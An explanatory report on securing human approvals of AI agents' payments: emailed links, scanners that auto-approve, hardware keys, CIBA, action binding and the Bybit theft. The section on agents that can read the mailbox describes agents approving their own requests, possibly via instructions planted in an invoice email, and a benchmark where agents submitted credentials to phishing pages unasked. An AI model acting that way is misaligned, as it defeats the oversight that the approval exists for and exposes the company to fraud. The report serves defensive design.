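For ethical reasons, Ramadan and colleagues never activated a reset link, so they could not tell how many of the 26 would have changed a password. Over 90% of the addresses came from urlscan.io, and the researchers searched for risky websites and keywords, so 26 in six million does not represent the rate across the web. They also could not estimate how many leaks their filters missed, and their count excludes leaked links that expired before they loaded them.

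They recommend that scanning services hide likely secrets before publishing a report, and that companies stop their security tools from submitting sensitive links to public services. Both are hard to do perfectly, because software cannot always distinguish a secret from an ordinary part of an address.

### Mail scanners that approve

If opening a link is enough to approve an action, a mail scanner can also trigger the approval when it opens the link to check for malware. Microsoft says that its automated systems may open links in emails without anyone clicking them, and that some mail programs load pages in advance to prepare previews.

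Kwitny (2023), in *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links*, described a company that emailed staff one link to approve a workflow and another to reject it. The system began approving workflows as soon as the email arrived. The "Approve" link came first, and when Kwitny swapped the two, the system rejected everything instead. Kwitny then confirmed from logged network addresses that Microsoft's Defender, a security product, was opening the links. The links contained long, random tokens, but this made no difference because the scanner had the email. Kwitny solved the problem by exempting the approval sender from phishing checks, but recognised that an outsider could now forge that sender's address to get past the filter.

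Other companies have had the same trouble. In *Send email with options automatically selects an option*, a post on a forum for Microsoft's workflow software, ACalderonCW reported that a workflow was selecting "Reject" by itself and that an earlier version had selected "Approve". Another user had traced the same fault to Mimecast, a mail filter that was checking every link.

The Plugin People's *Security Scanners consuming one time links*, a help page for an add-on to the project-tracking software Jira, describes a subtler version. When a person clicks the approval link, a scanner opens it first and uses up the token. The approval goes through, but the person sees a warning that somebody has already used the link.

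These reports come from forums and a help page, so they don't show how often scanners approve things. But Kwitny's swap was a good test, and the cause is simple enough that any one-click approval sent by email could have the same fault.

The standard defence, which is older than any of these cases, is for the emailed link to open a page with a button that sends the approval as a POST request. A browser normally uses POST to submit a form and GET to fetch a page, and a link in an email can produce only a GET request. Tennison advises that a GET request on a secret link should have no side effects, such as deleting something. Hoffman-Andrews pointed out that "unsubscribe" and "confirm your email" links commonly ignored this rule for convenience. In the forum thread, turning on a confirmation page solved the problem.

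A confirmation page works only if the scanner doesn't get past it. *Why are email security filters auto-clicking links in opt-in emails with Javascript* (2025), a page from the email-security company Suped, explains that scanners can run a page's code, including code that submits a form automatically. It recommends requiring a person to press a button or type in a short code. A button doesn't stop software that can press it, or a thief who has the link.

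Collab365, a website for users of Microsoft's office software, reports that Microsoft's documentation warns that mail filters can choose an option automatically. It also reports that the field for the responder's identity can be empty, so the resulting record may lack a name, as with n8n's link buttons.

### Expiry and revocation

Expiry is the most useful of these precautions because an expired link is harmless wherever it has leaked. Tennison gives the example of a reset link that lasts 15 minutes. That limit is enough protection for many purposes, but an attacker who is already intercepting the email can use the link before it expires.

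Fifteen minutes would also be too short for agent approvals, because the manager may be in a meeting and many requests would expire unseen. Elastic's approval step waits 24 hours by default, which gives the manager a fair chance to answer but also gives an attacker 96 times as long to find the link.

Many companies set no effective limit on how long a link works. About 46% of the 701 links that Danish and colleagues confirmed were more than two years old, and some dated from 2019. All of them still worked when the researchers opened them, so their full lifetimes are longer than these ages. Ramadan and colleagues returned to 2,000 of their flagged pages after 75 days and could still open 38% of them without signing in.

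A single-use link is protected after the manager has used it, for example if it later turns up in a log. Until then, anyone who has the link can use it first, and so can a scanner. If a thief uses it first, the manager will at least see a message that the link no longer works, though the add-on's users would probably blame the mail filter.

Links can also expire in response to events. Hoffman-Andrews recommended cancelling all of a user's outstanding reset links as soon as the password or the account's email address changes. Approval software could cancel a link when the agent withdraws the request or the manager changes jobs.

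A company can also revoke a link it knows has leaked. Tennison notes that everyone with permission often has the same link, so revoking it cuts them all off. Sending each approver a different link avoids this and lets the company see whose link someone used.

The harder part is detecting misuse. The W3C's 2014 draft pointed out that nothing distinguishes legitimate use of a secret link from illegitimate use, except perhaps the visitor's network address and type of browser. Kwitny could identify Microsoft's scanner because it connected from recognisable addresses, but these details would help much less in detecting a colleague in the same office. Revoking a link helps protect a shared document, where the damage grows with each day of access, but a stolen approval link does all its damage the first time someone uses it.

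### The Drift thefts

Programs hold bearer tokens too, and a theft in August 2025 showed that a large collection of them is valuable to thieves. Drift, a website chat assistant owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft, could connect to companies' customer records in Salesforce. After a company authorized the connection once, Drift kept an OAuth token, a string that lets one service use another on a customer's behalf without a password.

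Attackers stole these tokens from Drift and, according to Google's threat-intelligence researchers, used them to export data from many companies' Salesforce systems between August 8 and August 18. The researchers later said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers then searched the exported records for passwords and access keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on August 20. Investigators found that the attackers had first entered Salesloft's systems in March.

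Salesforce accepted the tokens from whoever presented them, without asking for the customers' passwords or running their login checks. Each token also gave standing access to far more data than a single conversation with a website visitor required. Approval links have an advantage here, because someone who steals a link for one payment can approve at most that payment.

But a company that sends thousands of approval links may also keep them all in one place, such as an outgoing mail queue, where a single breach could expose them all. The server that issues the links can reduce this risk by storing only a hash of each token, a scrambled form that lets it recognise the token but not recreate it. Drift could not have done this because it had to present the tokens itself. In that situation, the better defence is to check who is presenting a token, as the gateway in AgentCap does.

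### Agents that can read the mailbox

An approval link may reach the same AI agent that asked for approval. If the approval emails arrive in the mailbox that the invoice agent searches, the agent can read the link and, if it has a web browser, open it. An agent that can fill in forms can also click a confirmation button. The click then proves only that something with access to the mailbox opened the link.

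An agent can approve its own request without being malicious. A manager might tell it to clear everything in an inbox that includes the approval request. A fraudster could also put that instruction in the invoice email. If the developer has the agent compose the approval email, the agent may receive the token before it reaches the mailbox.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026) tests a closely related risk, that agents will leak passwords and personal records. The researchers gave agents this information for 15 fictional services and let them use simulated websites in a closed environment, some legitimate and others phishing pages. They counted a leak when an agent actually submitted any of the information to a destination that had no right to it.

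When the user supplied a phishing link and asked the agent to sign in, the seven models leaked information at rates ranging from 19.9% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. In a second test, the user asked the agent only to sort an inbox, and every model still leaked something. The rate was 1.8% for the two Claude models, 14.1% for GPT-5-mini and 40.1% for Qwen3.5-9B.

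The low rates are less reassuring than they look, because the agents avoided many phishing pages by doing very little. While sorting the inbox, Claude Opus 4.8 also submitted nothing in 88.3% of cases where the request was genuine. Some of the high rates overstate the danger, because the benchmark treats the correct website as unauthorized if the connection is unencrypted, and agents fell for this more often than for almost any other trick. When the researchers gave agents the official address and told them to compare it before signing in, GPT-5-mini's leak rate on direct requests fell from 71.9% to 22.4%.

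Ahmed and colleagues found that some agents sorting mail followed links and submitted passwords although the user had not asked them to sign in. The researchers did not test whether agents approve their own requests, but opening an approval link is simpler than signing in because the link already contains the only secret needed.

Better instructions would probably reduce the danger, but a company that keeps the link away from the agent doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement. A separate program can create the link and send it to a phone or mailbox that the agent cannot read. The mailbox stops being safe if someone connects it to the agent, for example to save the manager time. The Model Context Protocol also forbids servers from sending a user a link that is already authenticated.

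## What does a sign-in or hardware key prove?

In design B, someone who finds the approval email cannot approve the €48,000 payment without signing in as the finance manager and touching the manager's hardware key. Most leaks of an approval link are therefore not enough to let someone else approve the payment. The main remaining weak points are the session after sign-in, requests that an attacker starts, and the procedure for replacing a lost key.

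### Single sign-on and the cookie

Many companies use single sign-on, in which one service, the identity provider, checks employees' identities for all the company's applications. When the finance manager opens the payment system, it sends the manager's browser to the identity provider. The manager signs in there, and the identity provider returns a digitally signed statement naming the manager's account. The payment system checks the signature and never handles the password.

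This helps with approvals because the company can manage everyone's access in one place. South describes SCIM, a standard that updates accounts from the personnel system, so employees who leave can lose access to every connected application.

After the manager signs in, the payment system gives the browser a cookie, a string that the browser sends back with every later request so that the manager doesn't have to sign in again for each page. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for signing in with hardware keys and similar devices, lists setting such cookies among the things a server does after a successful sign-in. A cookie is usually a bearer token, so a thief who uses malware to copy it from the manager's laptop gets the manager's session, no matter how strong the sign-in was. The cookie is harder to leak than an approval link, because nobody emails it and the browser sends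 it only to the site that set it. But it is more useful to a thief, who can use it to do anything the manager can do on that site until the session ends.

The invoice agent can also use the manager's session if it operates a browser where the manager is already signed in. It can then open the approval page and press the button.

### Step-up authentication

Step-up authentication addresses this by requiring fresh or stronger proof of identity for one sensitive action. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines a standard way for a service to request that proof.

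Suppose the manager presses "Approve" at four in the afternoon. The approval page sends the request to the payment service with an access token, a string it received when the manager signed in that morning. The payment service rejects the request and returns an error code with its requirements, which can include acceptable sign-in methods and the maximum number of seconds since the last sign-in. The page then sends the manager to the identity provider to sign in again with the hardware key. The identity provider issues a new token that records the time and method of that sign-in. The page repeats the request with the new token, and the payment service accepts it.

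The new token can itself be a bearer token. The one in Bertocci and Campbell's example is valid for about 47 minutes and covers purchases in general, so a thief could use it for a different purchase during that time. The service can prevent most such misuse by also checking how recently the user signed in, with a limit of only five seconds in another of their examples. An application that used a token with such a short limit for routine work would constantly have to interrupt the user, so Bertocci and Campbell suggest keeping the old token for routine work.

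A malicious service could abuse its ability to trigger sign-in prompts. A service that requires stronger proof from only some users may also show attackers which accounts are worth targeting.

### How a hardware key signs

Web Authentication, usually shortened to WebAuthn, replaces the shared secret of a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. When the manager registers a hardware key with the payment system, the device creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which the server stores with the manager's account. A later sign-in or approval has five steps:

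1. The server generates a random challenge and sends it to the browser. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes, too many to guess.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the page's origin, which is essentially its web address up to the end of the domain name, such as `https://pay.example.com`. It sends the device a hash of this data and the name of the domain that is asking.
3. The device looks for a private key registered for that domain and waits for the manager to touch it, enter a PIN or scan a fingerprint.
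4. The device signs the browser's hash together with some data of its own: a hash of the domain name, a record of whether the manager touched or unlocked the device, and a signature counter.
5. The server checks the signature with the stored public key. It also confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, that the origin and domain are correct, and that the device recorded a user's presence.

In symbols, the signature is

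Sign(private key, device data ‖ SHA-256(browser data)),

where ‖ means joining two strings and SHA-256 is a standard method of hashing. Changing the challenge or the origin changes the hash, and the signature no longer matches.

A stolen signature can't be reused for a later request because that request will have a different challenge. The challenge can also be short-lived (W3C's sample code allows five minutes) without hurrying the manager, because the server needs to create it only when the manager opens the approval page. A secret link, by contrast, has to remain valid for as long as the request is open, which could be all day.

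The touch in step 3 proves only user presence, meaning that someone interacted with the device. User verification requires something such as a PIN or fingerprint and is meant to distinguish one person from another. WebAuthn's default setting is "preferred", which requests verification but does not require it, and the server then ignores whether it took place. A developer who keeps this setting may accept a touch from anyone who finds the manager's key plugged into an unlocked laptop. For a €48,000 payment, the developer should change the setting to "required".

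### Why a look-alike site gets nothing

A fraudster could build a copy of the payment system at `pay-example.com` and lure the manager there. If the manager signs in with a password or a six-digit code, they might type it into the copy, and the fraudster could then enter it on the real site, much as in the password-reset attack that Gelernter and colleagues tested.

With WebAuthn, the manager has nothing to type and doesn't have to notice the hyphen in the fake site's domain, `pay-example.com`. The fake site can fetch a real challenge from the payment system and pass it on, but the browser will not let the site ask for a key registered for `example.com`. If the site asks for a key for its own domain, the device has none. If a faulty device signed anyway, the signed data would contain the wrong origin and the server would reject it.

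This protection covers a domain, which may include more than the approval page. A page at `login.example.com` can use keys registered for `login.example.com` or `example.com`. If the company registers keys for `example.com`, an attacker who takes over a neglected page at `promo.example.com` can request signatures with them. The server should therefore accept only signatures made at the exact origin of the approval page. This check doesn't help if the attacker gets malicious code onto the approval page itself. W3C warns that such code can undo every guarantee WebAuthn offers.

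### NIST's three levels

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set rules for the people who use US government systems, and private companies can use them as a benchmark. They define three authentication assurance levels, or AALs. The requirements below come from the part of the guidelines titled *Authentication Assurance Levels*.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the user controls the account's password, key or other means of signing in | Basic | High | Very high |
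| Proof required | One factor | Two factors | Two factors, including a cryptographic key |
| Resistance to phishing | Optional | Must be available | Required |
| Deliberate action by the user, such as a touch | Optional | Recommended | Required |
| Private key that can leave the device | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Longest session | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |
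| Example | Password | Password and one-time code | Hardware key unlocked with a PIN |

The session limits are recommendations, except for the 12 hours at AAL3, which is compulsory.

An approval link has no assurance level because opening it doesn't authenticate anyone. A hardware key that needs only a touch is a single factor and reaches AAL1 by itself, but with a password it can reach AAL3. Passkeys, the WebAuthn credentials that many people keep on their phones, often synchronise between devices. Those that do can reach AAL2 but not AAL3, because synchronising requires the private key to leave the device.

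Design B can therefore reach the highest level, but only if the company asks for both factors when the manager approves. At AAL2, NIST lets a user whose session has gone idle resume it with only a password or a fingerprint. If the company allowed that for releasing €48,000, a colleague who knows the password and has the manager's laptop could approve the payment.

### Approval on a second device

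Step-up authentication requires the manager to be at a browser, but the manager often isn't at one when an agent works overnight. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the standard South recommends for agents, reaches the manager on another device instead.

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines the exchange. The agent's software proves its own identity to the identity provider and names the user to be contacted, for instance by email address. The identity provider immediately returns a reference number for the request, and the user authenticates and accepts or refuses, often on a phone. The software either checks for the result at intervals or waits for the identity provider to send the result or a notice that it is ready. If the user has agreed, the result includes an access token.

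Fernandez and colleagues had in mind situations such as a bank teller checking a customer's identity or a shopper paying at a till. The optional message in the request was meant for such situations. For example, the till and the shopper's phone display the same short code, and the shopper confirms that they match. An agent working overnight has no screen in front of the manager, so the manager has nothing to compare the code with. The message can still describe the payment, but the specification advises keeping it short and using simple characters.

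Another optional safeguard suits agents even less. The identity provider can require a secret code, known only to the user, before it sends anything to the user's phone, which stops strangers from bombarding the user with requests. A shopper can type the code at the till, but a manager who is asleep when the agent makes a request would have had to give the code to the agent's software in advance.

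CIBA also leaves the method of authentication to the identity provider. A product that advertises CIBA might require a hardware key, or it might accept a tap on an unlocked phone, so the company needs to ask which. According to *Asynchronous Authorization*, a guide from the sign-in software company Auth0, the user typically receives the request through an app notification, a text message or an email. The request can include structured details such as the amount and the payee, but these too are optional.

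### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that somebody used a private key registered to the manager's account, on the right website, in answer to a recent challenge, but not that the account belongs to the person named on it. NIST's authentication levels describe control of an account's sign-in methods, and NIST allows the account to have a pseudonym. Checking a person's real identity is a separate process with its own rules.

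A valid signature also doesn't prove that the manager used the key. According to W3C, user verification shows that the same "user" returned, but several people count as one user if they share a device. Two colleagues might both have fingerprints on the office tablet, or an assistant might know the manager's PIN. The server can't tell from the signature which of them used the key.

It is even harder to establish that the person understood what they approved. W3C defines consent as including reading and understanding the prompt, and treats a touch as a way to indicate it, but the device can record only the touch. A malicious site might also load the payment page inside its own page and cover part of it, so that the manager approves a transfer while believing they are doing something else. Signing the exact details of a payment would help with some of these problems, but not with a manager who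 approves out of habit.

The signature also does not show who started the request. W3C notes that a key that works only over USB or Bluetooth has an advantage, because an attacker must be within range to interact with it. W3C warns that when a request can come from far away, an attacker can trick users into authorizing it, even if the device checks that they are present.

### Device-code phishing

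Device-code phishing exploits this weakness by abusing a sign-in method for televisions and other devices where typing a password is awkward. The television requests a short code from the identity provider and displays it. The user opens the provider's website on a phone, enters the code and signs in, and the provider then gives the television an access token.

An attacker can request a code in the same way and send it to the finance manager, perhaps with a message saying it's needed to join a meeting. The manager opens the identity provider's real website, enters the code and signs in with the hardware key. The attacker's computer, which has been waiting as the television did, then receives a token for the manager's account.

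WebAuthn's protection against look-alike sites doesn't help here, because the manager never visits one. The challenge is fresh, the origin is correct and the right person touches the key. But the token goes to the wrong device, and the signature contains nothing about which device receives it.

CIBA requires the software making a request to authenticate to the identity provider, so a stranger cannot start one. But an attacker who controls the invoice agent may still be able to send requests through its software. Someone who receives a sign-in prompt without trying to sign in usually has good reason to refuse it. With agents, unexpected prompts are normal, so the manager loses that warning sign.

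A company can block device-code sign-in for accounts that never need it, probably including those of most people who approve payments. It can also tell approvers to open the approval system themselves and find the request there. This teaches them to ignore codes and links that arrive in messages, but it won't expose a false request from a hijacked agent.

### Enrolment and recovery

A hardware key is only as trustworthy as the procedure that registered it to the account. In W3C's sample registration, the user may have signed in with an existing username and password before adding the key. An attacker who knows that password could register their own key first, and every later signature from it would be valid.

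The attacker's key can be software, since WebAuthn allows a program to act as the device. The standard also includes commands for creating virtual devices for automated website testing, and a tester can set one to report that it has verified its user. Malware or a hijacked agent with access to the manager's session might therefore register a software key and approve payments without anyone touching a device.

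The defence is attestation, in which a device proves its model with a certificate from its manufacturer when the user registers it. The payment system can then accept only approved models. If it skips this check, W3C notes, it has no cryptographic proof that the key came from any particular model. But attestation doesn't show who owns the device, so an attacker could pass the check by buying the same model as the manager.

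Companies can also register keys before handing them out. *Works with YubiKey Spotlight* (2026), from the hardware key maker Yubico, promotes a service that ships preconfigured keys directly to employees and compares activating one to activating a credit card. In W3C's version of this process, the employer sends a temporary PIN separately, for instance by phone message, so someone who intercepts the parcel still needs the PIN.

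Recovery is the more common problem, because people lose keys. WebAuthn has no procedure for backing up a private key, so a manager who loses their only key may be locked out. Suppose the payment system emails a link for registering a replacement. A thief who can read the manager's mailbox could report the key lost, open the link, register a new key and approve the €48,000 payment. The payment is then only as secure as the mailbox. Password resets had the same weakness at most of the websites Li and colleagues examined.

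This is worse than design A in one respect. A record of a clicked link is obviously weak evidence, but the thief's replacement key leaves a record of a valid hardware signature from the manager's account. An investigator would have to check when and how the key was registered to see that anything was wrong.

W3C recommends letting each user register several keys. A manager who keeps a spare in the office safe will rarely need the recovery procedure, though anyone who can open the safe may be able to use the spare. When the manager does need recovery, the company could have a colleague check the manager's identity in person, notify the manager on every known device, and bar the new key from approving large payments for a few days. These precautions slow recovery, but a faster procedure would usually help a thief as well.

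### The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico framework

In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 and Yubico announced a framework that combines several of these methods for AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent identity and next-gen enterprise authentication prominent at RSAC 2026* (2026), the companies aim to prove that a verified human approved an agent's high-risk action.

Yubico describes the design in a post written with Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting. An agent built with IBM's watsonx software proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether it needs a person's approval. Routine actions go ahead without it. For the others, Auth0 uses CIBA to send the approver a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, the approver must also tap a YubiKey, Yubico's hardware key. The post suggests requiring approval for transfers above a threshold and for payments to new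 counterparties, so the payment in the invoice example would need approval whatever the amount, because the counterparty is new.

According to Kaul, the tap ensures that the approver is physically present, that nobody can replay or remotely manipulate the authorization, and that the approval belongs to "a specific verified identity". The post concludes that the framework provides non-repudiation, meaning proof that the approver cannot later deny. These are vendors' claims about their own products, and the post includes no test results.

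The claim about replay is sound if the system uses WebAuthn properly, because each challenge works only once. The claim about presence is also sound if it means only that somebody touched the key. The other claims are too strong. A remote attacker who can start a request can still trick a person into approving it, and the link to a verified identity depends entirely on how the company enrols people and replaces their keys. Whether a signature can settle a later dispute is partly a legal question.

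Yubico also credits the required tap with "neutralizing the risk of rogue scripts or hijacked sessions". The tap would stop a thief who has only a stolen cookie. But Yubico's example of the danger is a compromised orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents. If the orchestrator also chooses which actions to escalate or writes the request the approver sees, an attacker who controls it could present a fraudulent payment as routine or describe it misleadingly.

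What a hardware key proves depends largely on what it signs. An ordinary WebAuthn sign-in signs a random challenge that contains nothing about the payment. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* reports that newer YubiKey firmware is designed to sign individual actions, using a WebAuthn extension still in developer preview.

### What identity costs

Stronger authentication makes approval slower. Under NIST's recommendations for AAL3, a session ends after 15 idle minutes, so a manager who approves two payments a day will sign in for each of them. A manager who has left the key at the office cannot approve anything from home, and the company loses any discount the supplier offers for paying that day. Bertocci and Campbell acknowledge that a service may set requirements its users cannot meet, such as a type of device they don't own.

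Lockout is harder to manage for approvals than for ordinary work because the company may have chosen only one or two people who can approve. A spare key helps if the first is lost, but not if the approver is ill or resigns. The company should therefore register a deputy in advance. Otherwise, people under pressure to get a payment out on time will borrow the manager's key and PIN, and the record will wrongly show that the manager approved it.

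Sign-in is harder to arrange for approvers outside the company, such as a client approving an agent's purchase or a lawyer approving its changes to a contract, because they have no account with the company's identity provider. WebAuthn helps a little because people can use their own device with any number of websites, so the company doesn't have to send them a key. The company still has to establish who they are, create an account and remember to close it later. For a single approval, that could easily take longer than the decision itself, which is a large part of the appeal of emailed links.

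Identity-bound approval also records people's behavior. A log of who approved what, and when, shows when the manager was working and how quickly they responded. South warns that the traceability that auditors want can let others build detailed profiles of users across services. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that an application could report its device's location so that it can be compared with the location of the user's phone. This might catch some fraud, but it adds another sensitive item to the record.

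Some of this is avoidable. WebAuthn uses a different key pair for each website, so two sites cannot recognize the same person by comparing public keys. CIBA can likewise use a separate identifier for each service instead of an email address or phone number. South also points to cryptographic methods that let someone prove a single fact, such as being authorized to approve, without revealing a name, though these methods remain difficult to fit into existing identity standards. A supplier or bank might need only that fact, but the manager's employer will usually want the name.

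## Is the approved action the one that runs?

In design B, the finance manager can sign in properly, touch the right hardware key and still release a payment they never agreed to if the approval page shows one account number and the payment system uses another. Design A has the same weakness, even if the approval link never reaches anyone else. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an agent's action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. Careful handling of links and keys helps stop an agent from approving its own requests, but it doesn't ensure that the approved payment is the one that goes out.

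### Binding an approval to one payment

Action binding ties an approval to one exact tool call, so that it is void for any other. For the €48,000 payment, the software first writes the details in a fixed format:

```
{"account":"20417736","amount":"48000.00","currency":"EUR",
"expires":"2026-12-05T18:00:00Z","payee":"Hartmann Paper","request":"8841"}
```

The account number is shorter than a real European one. The request number stops anyone from using one approval for two identical payments. The software then hashes the record, and because a hash depends on every character, the format has to be fixed. A person would read "48000.00" and "48,000" as the same amount, but the two strings have unrelated hashes. Kodathala and colleagues use a published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which specifies details such as the order of the fields.

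The rest of the process has four steps:

1. A gateway that the agent cannot reach stores the record and calculates its hash, H, with SHA-256. H is always 256 bits long, whatever the length of the record.
2. The gateway shows the manager the payee, account, amount and expiry time, taking them from the stored record.
3. The manager approves, and the approval covers H. With a hardware key, the gateway builds H into the challenge that the key signs. With an approval link, the server can store H beside the link's token.
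4. Just before paying, the payment software writes out the call it is about to run in the same format and hashes it again. It pays only if SHA-256(call about to run) = H, the approval has not expired and nobody has used it before.

Suppose that after the manager approves, a hijacked agent changes the last digit of the account number from 6 to 7. The new hash will differ from H, so the comparison fails and the payment doesn't go through. The software doesn't have to recognise the new account as suspicious. Changing the amount by one cent would also void the approval.

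Kodathala and colleagues' gateway runs the stored record itself, so the agent cannot submit a different call after the approval.

Binding works as well with a link as with a key, provided nobody tampers with the server. An attacker who can change the server's records can replace both the payment and H, so a link offers little protection. With a key, the attacker would also need a new signature from the manager.

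Under exact binding, if the supplier adds €12 for delivery, the approval is void and the manager has to approve again. Kodathala and colleagues therefore let an approval leave a field open within a stated limit, such as any amount up to €48,500. The approval works for a fixed number of uses and expires at a fixed time, and every other field must still match.

A more serious limitation is that binding protects whatever the manager approved, even if the record already contained the fraudster's account number.

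### Seven fields, and what they miss

Coding agents, which write and run software, raise the same problem with commands instead of payments. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) proposes an approval token for these agents that binds seven fields. The fields carry over fairly easily to the invoice agent.

| Field | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Principal | The finance manager, who gave the approval |
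| Agent identity | The invoice agent, and none of its sub-agents |
| Session | The run in which the agent asked |
| Tool | `pay_supplier` |
| Arguments | A hash of the payee, account and amount |
| Scope | The range of calls the approval permits, here a single payment |
| Expiry | Six o'clock this evening |

The agent and session fields are easy to forget. Without them, a sub-agent could use an approval that the manager gave the main agent, or an agent could reuse it the next day.

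In Wang's tests, binding these recorded fields stopped some mismatches between what a person approved and what ran, but not those caused by an approved command's side effects. A payment tool could have the same gap. If `pay_supplier` also saves the account as the supplier's default, one approved payment changes where all later payments go, even though every recorded field matches. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Tiwari et al., 2026) describes proposals that bind an approval to a command's wider effects. This is harder because somebody has to work out those effects before the person approves. For payments, it's probably easier to build a tool that only makes the payment.

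### What you see is what you sign

A signature over the right hash is of little use if the manager saw the wrong details. The screen must show the signer exactly what the signature covers, a principle security engineers call "what you see is what you sign". An ordinary hardware key can't ensure this because, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, it signs the challenge without displaying it. The manager has to rely on the page to show the right details.

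An agent that requests approval often also controls the screen that shows the request. If it asks "Shall I go ahead?" in its own chat window, it writes the question and can tamper with the answer. Sending the request to a manager's phone protects the answer, but if the agent still writes the text, it can leave out details such as a new account number.

Kodathala and colleagues have the gateway generate the approval card from the stored record. The agent may add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted. They also require different records to produce different cards. This rules out some common shortcuts, such as showing only the last four digits of an account number, since two accounts can share them.

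The card was tested on 15 language models acting as automated approvers, which some companies already use. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's own description of the action and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. A language model reads every line it gets, but a busy manager may not, so these results are weak evidence of how a manager would perform.

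### The European rule on payments

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) already requires a form of action binding, known as dynamic linking, for remote electronic payments. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the payer's authentication must produce a code specific to both. Any change to either one invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout authentication.

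The code can include part of the account number or none of it, as long as it meets the regulation's requirements, so it doesn't have to be a hash of that number. The European Banking Authority gave this answer in *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*. It had been asked whether a code could be based on only the digits of an account number, since some bank devices have no letter keys. A bank could presumably store the payee's details on its own server beside a random code, much as an approval server can store H beside a link's token.

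The rule applies to banks and other payment providers. It doesn't cover the company's internal approval step or non-payment actions such as deleting a database. It also has exemptions that matter for agents. A payer can put a payee on a trusted list, and the bank may then skip strong authentication for later payments to that payee, though not for changes to the list. National authorities can also exempt dedicated business payment systems that they consider equally secure. A company whose agent pays through such a system can't assume that the bank will ask the manager to confirm a payment.

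A new EU regulation will replace parts of this framework. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reported that member states' ambassadors approved it in April. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), Parliament has scheduled its final vote for December 14, and the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. Until then, the current rules apply. Since October 2025, they have required banks in the euro area to check that the payee's name matches the account number before sending a transfer in euros. That check might catch the fraudster's account, which binding would miss.

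### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how they did it.

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline. Any transfer out of it needed signatures from at least three authorized people. Each signed with a hardware wallet, a device that holds a private key, like a hardware key. Bybit managed the process through Safe{Wallet}, another company's web application, which displayed each proposed transfer and collected the signatures.

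The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the application's code, changing how it worked only for Bybit's signers. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the transfer the signers opened as a routine top-up of the company's online wallet. The page displayed that transfer but sent a different transaction to be signed. The signers approved it, which gave the attackers control of the cold wallet.

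The three signers relied on a false display. No one had impersonated them or stolen their keys. Bybit said that outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in in its own systems. The signatures covered exactly the transaction that ran, so binding them to it did not help.

The hardware wallets could have exposed the deception because they have their own screens. Some models show a transaction's fields, but others cannot decode them, so their users sign blind. Rivas and colleagues could not establish exactly what each signer saw, but they conclude that the signers trusted the web page and signed blind.

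Reading the fields might not have been enough either. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and false transactions would have looked, and found that both screens were similar and full of long codes. The most important difference was in the field for the type of operation, but this was not a certain warning because Bybit had legitimately used the false transaction's type in January.

A missing check made the attack easier. After the first person signed, the altered page sent Safe's server the details of the genuine transfer with the signature for the false one. The two did not match, but the server seems to have accepted them and passed them on to the other signers. Safe has since added a check that the signature matches the details. This would have stopped this version of the attack, but attackers who controlled the page could have falsified the later signers' screens another way.

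Rivas and colleagues also suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that allowed only ordinary transfers. A device can describe an ordinary transfer in plain words, but a transaction that can run any program is hard to describe. Agents' tools differ in the same way. The payment tool in the invoice example has only a handful of fields, which all fit on a small screen. But an approval card for a tool that runs arbitrary commands can be completely accurate and still give the manager no useful information.

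### Do people read what they approve?

Online banks once relied heavily on text messages that repeated the details of a transfer and asked the customer to check them. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested how well this check protected people when an attacker had changed the account number. The attack succeeded in 21% of cases when five or more digits were different, and in 61% when only one was.

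So most people missed the kind of change that a hash comparison always catches. But the hash can catch it only after the approval. If someone alters the account number before the gateway stores the record, the manager has to notice the change.

The presentation *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (2016) takes the 21% figure as proof that comparing account numbers by eye is not secure at all. That seems too harsh, since the customers stopped 79% of the obvious attacks. But a company would hardly accept one failure in five on payments of €48,000.

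*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) proposes that a separate device show the transaction again before the user confirms it. An attacker would then have to compromise both devices, but only if the user compares the details. Otherwise, compromising the first device is enough.

In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 cryptocurrency users, who approve transactions they can't reverse. Most said they checked the amount (78%) and the recipient's address (71%), but few looked at fields such as the expiry time. About 64% mainly trusted familiar wallets and brands, while 32% relied on the contract data itself.

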